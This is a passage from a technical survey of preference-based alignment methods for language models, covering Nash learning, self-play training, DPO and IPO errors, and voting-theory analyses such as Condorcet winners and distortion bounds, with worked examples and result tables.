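Swamy and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of updates, the average of all these policies approaches the equilibrium over time. To use the average, a developer would have to keep every past policy and pick one at random for each response. In practice, Swamy and colleagues return the single policy that does best on validation data.

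In one of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot chose which direction to walk, and each direction lost to those just ahead of it around the circle. At equilibrium, the robot spreads its choices evenly around the circle. During training, it instead kept moving from one direction to the next in full circles, so it matched the equilibrium only on average.

A fixed reference policy can stop the circling by pulling the policy inwards at every step. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* proves that INPO's latest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium. Munos and colleagues mention MTPO, an algorithm with the same update, whose convergence speed depends on the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy, which is extremely small for a language model. Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on this probability.

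Two later methods are designed to reach the unregularised equilibrium without averaging. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, solve a series of regularised games and periodically move the reference policy to the latest solution. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study optimistic multiplicative weights, which adjusts each step using the change in win rates since the last one. After an initial phase, this method converges quickly if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The 90/60/60 cycle meets this condition, but a language model's full set of responses almost certainly doesn't. Every possible text, including gibberish, would have to win exactly half its comparisons with the equilibrium policy.

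### The first language-model experiments

Munos and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5X model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a three-billion-parameter T5X preference model on 92,820 human comparisons and, for the RLHF baseline, a reward model of the same size on the same data. The preference model matched human choices on about 78% of test pairs and the reward model on about 76%. They trained every policy for 10,000 steps and used PaLM 2 Large to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison between policies.

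| Training opponent | Wins against the starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Starting model only (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

As β increases, the results against RLHF fall from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rise to 56.1%, changes larger than the sampling error of about two percentage points. Differences between training runs may explain this, so the 59.8% could partly reflect a lucky run. Munos and colleagues say they aimed to show that the method works in practice, not that it beats RLHF.

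The last row is more informative because its policy maximises the average win rate against the reference policy, which is IPO's objective when μ is the reference policy. Self-play beat this policy in 79% of comparisons, and Munos and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to its one opponent.

Saturation may also have contributed. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds, the starting model's responses have a reward of 0, and two better responses have rewards of 4 and 6. These beat the starting model 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, so a policy trained against it gains almost nothing by moving from the first to the second, even though the second beats the first 88% of the time. IPO's bounded win rates keep the penalty effective, but they also weaken the training signal once a policy beats its opponents almost every time. An opponent that improves during training restores the signal, even if nobody's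 preferences are cyclic.

Calandriello and colleagues used models of the same sizes and the same judge, but their policies summarised news articles. They ran each method with three random seeds and compared every pair of runs on 2,000 prompts. Online IPO beat online DPO and online SLiC 60.8% of the time each, Nash-MD 62.1% and standard reinforcement learning 79.1%. It also won 51.5% of comparisons with IPO-MD, but that margin was within the variation between runs.

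The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair than the others because the researchers fixed that baseline first, then picked the settings and checkpoints of the other methods that did best against it. The result against Nash-MD doesn't show which method solves the game better, because online IPO's best τ was 1 and Nash-MD's was 0.008, and these penalties lead to different equilibria. The comparison with online DPO is the most useful, since both methods used fresh samples and the same kind of preference model. It suggests that the squared loss helps even when the data are not fixed.

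### Results on chat models

Later studies mostly use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a strong model. The scores below are win rates corrected for answer length.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with SPPO on about 60,000 prompts, using PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. The trained model won 28.53% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, up more than 11 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 38.77% with SPPO. They report that repeated DPO and IPO training tended to reduce performance on other benchmarks, whereas SPPO kept improving.

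Other researchers found SPPO less stable. *RSPO* (2025), whose method is unrelated to Kallus's RSPO, warns that over several rounds the policy can move far from the reference policy, towards responses that a small model such as PairRM evaluates inaccurately. It adds a penalty for moving away from the original reference policy. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes rapid collapse in uncorrected SPPO and reports 40.95% for its corrected version on Llama-3-8B.

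Tsai and colleagues give the most detailed account of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). They rebuilt the practical version from its published description and trained two models for three rounds, with GPT-4o supplying ratings and sample answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary offline DPO. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, but its average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

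Much of the gain may come from the sample answers. Without them, the Llama model scored 37.0% in a separate set of runs, compared with 43.9% for the full method. GPT-4o was also the judge and the opponent, so the policy may have learned to sound like GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B supplied the ratings instead, the model kept 62% of its gain. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not test cyclic preferences or the mixture of policies to which DNO's guarantee applies.

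Such scores also don't show that a policy has to be trained through a game to reach them. Tsai and colleagues cite 42.6% for INPO, starting from a Llama-3-8B model, and 44.7% for SimPO, which starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trains offline and gives each response a single score. We can't use these numbers to rank the methods, because the starting models and preference data differ, and we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from the equilibrium.

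The clearest evidence on cycles comes from small artificial problems. Swamy and colleagues combined three populations with different rankings of three options, so that majority preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly for many population sizes, while a policy trained on a reward model usually settled on one option. When the researchers randomly flipped some labels in robot-control tasks, SPO matched the reward model in some and did noticeably worse in others. They attribute the worse results to the reward model averaging out noise, which SPO does not do.

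### Other versions of the game

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has one player, the leader, respond first and the other, the follower, reply after seeing that response. Randomising no longer protects the leader, so it should pick the response that wins the largest share of votes against its strongest rival. In the 90/60/60 example, a and c each win 40% against their strongest rivals and b wins only 10%, so a and c are equally good choices for the leader. The follower learns to improve on a given response, so a developer can also use it after training to revise the leader's answers.

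In multiplayer versions, a policy plays against several opponents. If each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others and all use the same policy, the equilibrium condition is the same as with two players. The extra opponents matter only if they differ, for example because some are earlier versions of the policy.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) studies risk-sensitive players. Under the standard payoff, a policy that wins every comparison on half the prompts and none on the rest scores the same as one that wins half its comparisons on every prompt. A risk-averse player would prefer the second policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the standard two-player game to image-generating diffusion models.

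### The cost of a moving opponent

DPO and IPO can train on labels collected once. In the game, the opponent changes as the policy learns, so the developer needs new responses and new comparisons throughout training. Calandriello and colleagues report that training their 770-million-parameter policy for 20,000 steps took about 24 hours, and they used twice as many processors for online methods as for offline ones. Tsai and colleagues needed about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o for one three-round run, which took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors.

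*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes how SPPO estimates win rates by comparing every pair among the responses it samples for a prompt. If the preference model reads two responses at once, the compute required rises quickly with the number of samples. INPO and online IPO avoid much of this computation because they need only one comparison for each pair of samples.

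Sampling from the current policy can also miss good responses that the policy rarely produces. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a second policy to search for informative responses and keeps the trained policy close to examples of good answers.

People can rarely supply comparisons at this speed, so almost all the language-model experiments use a learned preference model or an AI judge. The policy then approaches an equilibrium of that model's preferences. If noisy labels produce a false cycle in those preferences, the equilibrium policy will randomise over responses that people would rank consistently. A second AI judge may share the first one's errors and so miss them in evaluation. The risk is greatest when the same model provides the ratings and judges the result. Judges can also favour a policy trained on data from a related model. Tsai and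 colleagues cite research that measured this bias with a "preference-leakage score". The score averaged about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and about 3% to 9% when the judge and the data generator only shared a model family.

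## How each objective settles disagreement between people

When people disagree, every objective acts as a voting rule. Without a KL penalty, and under the conditions described earlier, DPO and IPO choose the response with the highest average win rate, as the Borda count does. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows that the unpenalised Nash equilibrium is the voting rule called maximal lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each option, and it is maximal if no other lottery beats it more than half the time.

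### Pooling two groups that follow Bradley–Terry

A population can violate Bradley–Terry even if everyone in it follows the model exactly. This can happen when, for example, 40% of annotators belong to one group and 60% to another, and each group has its own scores.

| Annotators | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (40%) | 99% | 99% | 99.99% |
| Second group (60%) | 25% | 25% | 10% |
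| Pooled | 54.6% | 54.6% | 46.0% |

Within each group, the odds multiply as Bradley–Terry requires. In the pooled data, the first two percentages would imply under Bradley–Terry that 59% prefer a to c, but only 46% do. The majorities form a cycle, which no single set of scores can represent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, in general, one Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of several. A poor fit to pooled labels is therefore not evidence that individuals deviate from Bradley–Terry.

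### Near-copies of a response

The average win rate of a response depends on its opponents, so adding an option can change which response comes first. *Jackpot!* gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Between red and blue alone, blue wins three votes to two. With green included, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first under the Borda count. Nobody's preference between red and blue has changed, but red gains more from the comparisons with green because all five people rank it above green, while only three rank blue above green.

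*Jackpot!* tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated choices. Standard RLHF learned to answer "blue" when there were two colours and "red" when there were three. A policy trained by self-play with SPO answered "blue" in both cases. When the preferences formed a symmetric cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF chose only one. The answers were one word long, training used no KL penalty, and SPO used the exact vote shares in the dataset, so the test confirms the theory but provides little evidence about longer text.

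Exact copies can also change the Borda winner. In the earlier example, a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% and b beats c 99%, so b has the highest average win rate. If a developer adds two copies of b and keeps μ uniform, a overtakes b by 0.580 to 0.578, because a beats each copy 60% of the time while b only ties with them.

The unpenalised equilibrium treats copies as one option. Two copies do equally well against every opponent and tie with each other, so a policy's payoff depends only on the total probability it gives them. In the 90/60/60 cycle, the equilibrium gives c a probability of 2/3. If the developer adds a copy of c, the two share that 2/3 in any proportion. This holds only for exact copies. Adding a near-copy that wins 50.1% of comparisons with a rival, where the original won 49.9%, can shift all of the policy's probability.

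IPO can have the same protection if the copies split the original's probability under both μ and the reference policy. The problem arises when one idea gets more weight in the comparisons. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that ordinary regularised reward learning is sensitive to near-copies, and that a version which gives less weight to responses that resemble others is not. A developer can therefore address the problem without game-based training.

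Small changes in sampling can change which response DPO favours, even without copies. In an example from *Direct Alignment*, two groups of equal size rate three responses. One group gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the sampling distribution μ from 2% to 4% makes DPO favour the first response over the second. The equilibrium is always the second response, which beats the first 50.2% of the time and the third 52.0% of the time.

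### When a majority winner exists

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by a majority. When none exists, the unpenalised equilibrium has to randomise. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that it then randomises over at least three responses if no pair is exactly tied.

They also calculate how likely a winner is when m annotators independently draw rankings of n responses. The rankings may be uniformly random, or some responses may tend to rank higher, provided that the weights behind those tendencies stay within fixed limits. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks as

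n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three annotators this is n^(−1/2), so having 100 times as many responses makes a winner about a tenth as likely. With many annotators it approaches 1/n. The probability of at least one majority cycle meanwhile approaches 1 exponentially fast.

Liu and colleagues' results apply to panels of fixed size. They show that cycles are easy to produce in small panels, but not that large populations have them. Under the same ranking model, the chance that one person ranks y above y′ follows Bradley–Terry exactly. A large enough population would therefore have a Condorcet winner whenever one response has the greatest weight, and cycles in a panel would be sampling error. The fixed limits on the weights also exclude responses that are far better than the rest and gibberish that almost nobody would pick.

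Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which payoffs preserve the majority's choice. They replace the preference probability in the game with a function Ψ(p), as ΨPO does. The equilibrium always picks a Condorcet winner if and only if a win pays at least as much as a tie and a loss pays less. When no winner exists, a natural fallback is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group by a majority. For a Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, the policy stays inside this set if and only if losses pay less than ties and

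Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(1/2).

Log-odds meet both conditions, as long as no preference is certain. The majority property therefore comes from playing the game and would still hold with log-odds. Even if a learned preference model gets the percentages wrong, the game still selects the Condorcet winner as long as the model gets the majorities right and assigns ties 50%. Staying inside the Smith set also requires the two probabilities for each pair to add up to 1, which not every preference model ensures.

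### Reproducing population shares

Under majority rule, a large minority may never get the response it prefers. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that response, as do unpenalised RLHF, DPO and IPO. If support falls to 49%, they all switch to the other response. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to both the exclusion of the minority and the sudden switch.

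Population-proportional alignment has a different aim. If a share w of people rank a response first, the policy should produce it with probability at least αw, where α is between 0 and 1 and α = 1 means exact proportionality. A simple voting rule achieves exact proportionality by picking a person at random and producing that person's favourite response.

Pairwise data can't support that rule, because they don't determine how many people rank each response first. Suppose half of a population ranks the responses *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. In a second population, half rank them *b*, *a*, *c* and half rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but half the people in the first population rank *a* first and nobody in the second does.

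The comparisons limit the share of people who could have each response as their favourite. If only 30% prefer a response to some rival, it can't be the favourite of more than 30%. Kim and colleagues work out which shares fit all the comparisons and build a policy close to them. A setting lets the developer move gradually from proportionality towards the Condorcet winner.

Shi and colleagues prove that changing the game's payoff can't solve this problem in general. Even if Bradley–Terry holds, no smooth Ψ guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy reflecting the full diversity of preferences. A KL penalty can do better in special cases, such as the earlier two-response example, where DPO with τ = 1 reproduces the annotators' shares.

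Proportionality counts only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second may get no probability. Also, if 10% of annotators prefer a false answer to a factual question, a proportional policy gives that answer one time in ten. Proportionality makes more sense for matters of taste or opinion, where a response can suit some people without being wrong for the others.

### What anonymous labels leave out

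A third aim is to maximise average reward, which depends on how much each person gains or loses. In the sign-estimator example, a response wins 51.4% of comparisons but lowers average reward by 0.8, because a minority loses heavily. The response would win the same percentage if everyone gained 0.055 units, but average reward would then rise.

If each annotator gives one anonymous label, the two populations generate identical data, so no loss function can distinguish them, even with more labels. *Direct Alignment* proves that the same problem arises under any continuous choice model, so replacing Bradley–Terry cannot fix it.

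Two equally large groups are a partial exception. If both follow Bradley–Terry, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average reward, because two equal groups meet the sign estimator's symmetry condition. But the vote doesn't show the size of the gap in average reward, which a KL-penalised policy also depends on. If one group gains 10 units and the other loses 9, the average gain is 0.5, but the vote is 50.004% to 49.996%, from which DPO infers a gap of 0.00016. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with two annotators, any method's estimate of average reward can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

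With three groups, the order can be wrong too. In a summarisation example from *Direct Alignment*, a third of people strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium-length ones. The rewards are as follows.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

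Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but beat each alternative 50.3% of the time. DPO and IPO rank them first, and the unpenalised equilibrium produces only medium summaries.

*Direct Alignment* also looked for such conflicts in a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The answer "not at all likely" had the highest estimated average reward, while "not too likely" had the highest average win rate. The reward estimates assume a choice model for three political groups, so they illustrate the conflict but don't measure how common it is.

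Developers can account for disagreement better if they know who gave each label. If the same person labels two pairs, a developer can estimate how much rewards vary between people and approximately correct DPO for that variation. *Direct Alignment* derives a loss that finds the right policy when every type of user labels every pair. But the loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and the paper proves that no loss of this kind can use the rest. Training a separate reward model for each type uses those pairs too, but takes more computation.

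### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage in the worst case. They give every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that each chooses y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). Here β measures how sharply choices respond to utility and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. The distortion of a method is

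the best achievable average utility / the average utility the method achieves,

taken for the worst possible population as the number of labels grows without limit. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of what was possible. When there is a limit on KL divergence, the best policy must respect it too.

Their bounds depend on the quantity

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

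which is close to β/2 when β is large. If a person picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, β is 4.6 and D is 2.34.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per person | at least D | at least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | more than D, at most D² | can grow exponentially with β |

For large β, the lower bound for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit is about β, twice that of Nash learning. IPO chooses the same response as RLHF and DPO in that case. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses and that the comparisons cover every response.

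#### Why no method can do better than D

The logistic function flattens out, so a strong preference counts for less in the vote than its strength warrants. Suppose β = 4.6 and 10% of people assign a utility of 1 to response a and 0 to every other response. The other 90% assign 0 to a and 0.048 to every other response. Every pair of responses then splits the vote 50–50, so the labels can't identify a, even though its average utility is 0.100 and the others' is 0.043. If there are many responses, choosing from the labels is a guess that will almost always miss a and get a response with about 2.3 times less average utility.

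#### Why Nash learning reaches the bound

1. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with any policy the KL limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. The logistic curve lies between straight lines over the possible range of utility differences. This gives p(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ β(U(y)/4 − ℓU(y′)), where U is average utility and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.
3. Averaging over responses from the two policies makes the left side at least zero, so a quarter of the equilibrium policy's utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's.
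4. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

RLHF compares responses indirectly, through opponents drawn from μ, so the proof must apply the inequality to both the chosen response and the best one, which gives D².

A KL limit makes this indirect comparison more dangerous. Suppose 4% of people give a, b and c utilities of 0, 1 and 0, while 96% give them 0.22, 0 and 1. With β = 4.6, b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time, although a beats b 70% of the time. If c makes up 99% of μ, with a and b sharing the rest equally, the scores depend mostly on comparisons with c, so b scores higher than a. Now suppose the reference policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit allows large shifts only between a and b. RLHF moves to b, which has an average utility of 0.04, although a would give 0.21. Nash learning compares a and b directly and moves to a.

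The example requires a comparison distribution very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how badly RLHF can perform when the two are the same. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, while the bound for Nash learning still holds. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, revisit the exponential bound with an analysis of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

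A method that uses extra information can achieve distortion below the lower bound. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reduces distortion to 1 in its model by also recording how long each person took to choose.

### The case for majority rule

A developer may have good reason to aim for majority support instead of the highest average reward, because averaging requires a common scale for different people's gains, and choices alone don't supply one. Under Bradley–Terry, someone who picks one response over another 99% of the time has a reward gap of 4.6 between them, whether they care deeply about the difference or just choose consistently. Adding up these gaps gives consistent people more influence. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by giving everyone utilities from 0 to 1 and the same β, but that is also an assumption about how to compare people.

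Majority rule needs only the direction of each person's preference. *Jackpot!* also argues from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no deterministic rule for ranking three or more options can meet three modest conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options, and not letting one person dictate the result. It cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of these conditions adapted to lotteries, given some assumptions about how individuals rank lotteries. *Jackpot!* answers the objection that no text could beat every other possible text by pointing out that the Smith set always exists. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries, any of which would do.

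These arguments are strongest when the majority winner is also acceptable to everyone else. In the 60/60/99 example, the equilibrium always gives a, which 40% of people rank last. DPO and IPO favour b, which everyone except one person ranks first or second, and many would call b the better compromise.

The distortion bound does not protect such a minority either. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning's guarantee covers the average over the whole population but not groups within it. The paper examines whether the same guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups at once, but the developer must specify those groups in advance.

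## Errors caused by limited policies and uneven comparison data

DPO can favour the wrong response when the policy is too limited to express the annotators' rewards, even if all annotators follow the same Bradley–Terry model and the developer has unlimited labels. The outcome then depends on which pairs the annotators compared. Under IPO, the choice of pairs can reverse a ranking even when the policy has no such limit.

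### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, explain the problem geometrically. The rewards of three responses form a point in three-dimensional space. A policy that can give the responses any probabilities can express every such point, up to a constant added to all three rewards. A policy with fewer parameters can express only some of them. If the true rewards are not among these, DPO projects them onto the rewards the policy can express. This projection is the weighted fit that Pukdee and colleagues describe, so pairs with more comparisons influence the result more.

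In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform, with θ = 0. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, so the policy can't raise both relative to response 3.

With τ = 1, the implied reward gap is 2θ between responses 1 and 2, θ between 1 and 3, and −θ between 2 and 3. No single θ matches the true gaps of −1, 1 and 2, which require θ to be −0.5, 1 and −2 respectively. If the data contain 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and 5 of each of the other two pairs, the 50 comparisons pull θ towards 1, and DPO arrives at θ = 0.40.

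The table gives the resulting probabilities of the three responses and the average true reward, which is 1 under the reference policy. DPOP is a version of DPO that also penalises lowering the preferred response's probability.

| Method | Counts 5, 5, 50 | Reward | Counts 10, 10, 10 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| IPO | 37%, 30%, 33% | 0.97 | 30%, 37%, 33% | 1.03 |
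| DPOP | 37%, 30%, 33% | 0.97 | not reported | not reported |
| AuxDPO | 19%, 51%, 30% | 1.20 | 19%, 51%, 30% | 1.20 |

When comparison counts are uneven, DPO, IPO and DPOP all make the best response the least likely and lower the average reward. DPO and IPO improve on the reference policy when the counts are equal.

No choice of link function would prevent the reversal. At θ = 0, the slope of the expected loss on each pair is proportional to 2p − 1 for every differentiable loss in the family that Tang and colleagues describe. The log-ratio gaps here are linear in θ, so the total loss is convex and its slope at zero determines which way θ moves. The losses differ only in how far they move the policy. With 5 comparisons on each of the other pairs, minimizing any of these losses favours response 1 over response 2 once there are more than 18 comparisons of responses 1 and 3.

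RLHF avoids the reversal if its reward model can learn the true rewards. Maximising the average reward minus the KL penalty over the same one-parameter policies gives θ ≈ −1.0, with probabilities of 9%, 66% and 25% and an average reward of 1.42. The comparison counts no longer affect the result, because RLHF weights each response by how often the policy produces it. If the reward model had the same one-parameter limit, RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO.

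### AuxDPO

To correct the projection, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable offset δ to the implied reward of each response. The AuxDPO loss for a pair is

−log σ(τh(y_w, y_l) + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)).

Unrestricted offsets could fit the labels without changing the policy. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that, if used as rewards in RLHF, would not move the policy away from the reference. To a first approximation, the average of δ(y) · ∇log π(y) under the reference policy must be zero, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.

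In the example, this condition forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset. The shared offset absorbs their comparisons with response 3, so θ depends only on the comparison between responses 1 and 2. That comparison gives 2θ = −1, so θ = −0.5 regardless of the counts.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution when the penalty is strong. With τ = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.05 and RLHF gives −0.053. With τ = 1, AuxDPO moves the policy in the right direction but only about half as far as RLHF.

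The language-model experiments used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of them correctly before preference training. The table gives its accuracy after training on pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions or on the general preference dataset UltraFeedback.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
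| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |

A separate test measured how often three models scored the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 settings, and IPO beat AuxDPO in one. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when training changed only the last layer or a small adapter, as expected if limited capacity causes DPO's errors.

The offsets may not work in a large model as they do in the example. A batch contains only a few pairs, while the model has billions of parameters, so the gradients for the responses in a batch are probably linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero would satisfy the condition exactly. The implementation replaces the condition with a penalty and keeps the offsets away from zero, so something else may explain part of the gains.

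### When RLHF and DPO each do better

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when either the reward model or the policy is too limited. It assumes Bradley–Terry, unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and measures the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the best policy | Result |
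|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good and can be better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good and can be better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

The one-parameter example with equal counts belongs to the second row. DPO raises the score from the reference policy's 1 to 1.11, but RLHF raises it to 1.15. Fresh comparisons don't always close such a gap. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO still does worse than RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to bring the two objectives closer. But when the reward model and policy have the same limits, online DPO can beat both RLHF and standard DPO.

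Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the bottleneck more often than the reward model. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token based on the value of everything that could follow it.

They also argue that RLHF can need fewer labels than DPO. In a constructed two-token task, the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n labels, the reward model's squared error is at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least about d/n. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and 100,000 labels, these bounds are 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. With 10 million labels, they are 0.003 and 0.001, so the bounds show an advantage for RLHF only when labels are scarce relative to the number of features.

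Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, agreed with these predictions. When the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they restricted the reward model instead, online DPO did better. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, a separate reward model gained an advantage over DPO's implied reward as the number of labels fell.

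### A condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods agree only if the best RLHF policy makes each preferred response more likely than the rejected one. This requires

log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/τ.

The condition fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly. Even then, Yang and colleagues' equations give DPO and RLHF the same target, which is the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by τ. This contradicts their conclusion that DPO pursues a different objective from RLHF when the condition fails. The condition determines only whether the shared optimum ranks the pair as annotators do.

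The condition fails in the earlier example where 60% of annotators prefer a response that the reference policy produces 30% of the time. With τ = 1, DPO and RLHF would both raise that probability to only 39%.

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin from the implied reward gap in DPO's loss. The margin is larger when the reference policy assigns low probability to the two responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 26.9% for IPO. CPO gives annotators more weight relative to the reference policy than the original KL objective does. The optimal reward gap under CPO is still infinite for an isolated pair with one label.

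### Pairs that are not independent draws

IPO's derivation requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from the same μ. In general, at the minimum of its loss, the implied reward of a response equals

the average implied reward of its opponents + its win rate against them − 1/2.

With independent draws, every response is compared with the same mix of opponents, so the first term is the same for all and the win rates determine the ranking. When the opponents differ, a good response can rank lower because it was compared only with strong ones.

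Suppose four responses have rewards of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators follow Bradley–Terry. The developer collects many labels, but only on three pairs: response 1 against 2, response 3 against 4, and response 1 against 4. The better response wins 88%, 88% and 99.8% of these comparisons.

| Response | True reward | DPO's implied reward | IPO's implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
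| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IPO ranks response 3 above response 2, although 88% of annotators would prefer response 2. The reward gap of 6 between responses 1 and 4 has little more effect than a gap of 2, because win rates can't exceed 100%. Response 2 then loses most of that small lead in its comparison with response 1. DPO recovers all four rewards because its link function is correct.

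Here, replacing DPO with IPO introduces an error that DPO does not make. Weighting the labels to match independent draws would correct the error if every pair had some labels, but it cannot correct for pairs that have none.

### The choice of μ

Even when responses are drawn independently, the developer must still choose μ. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues prove that DPO gives the same policy for every μ if and only if preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Triangle-curl is zero for every μ under exactly the same condition. Their proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. The one-parameter example violates this assumption, and DPO's result there depends on the counts even though Bradley–Terry holds.

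Choosing μ to suit the preferences can improve IPO's ranking. Suppose one response beats every other by a majority. If μ draws that response almost every time, IPO ranks it first, because it scores about 50% against itself and every other response scores less than 50% against it. But the developer would need to know or estimate which response wins before choosing μ.

Sometimes no μ gives the right order. Suppose response 1 beats 2 and response 3 beats 4, each 51% of the time. Response 1 beats 3 70% of the time and 4 60% of the time, while response 2 beats 3 95% of the time and 4 85% of the time. The majority preferences are consistent and rank the responses 1, 2, 3, 4. But IPO ranks 1 above 2 only if μ puts almost all its probability on responses 1 and 2, and it ranks 3 above 4 only if μ puts almost all its probability on responses 3 and 4.

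### Repeated training on the model's own outputs

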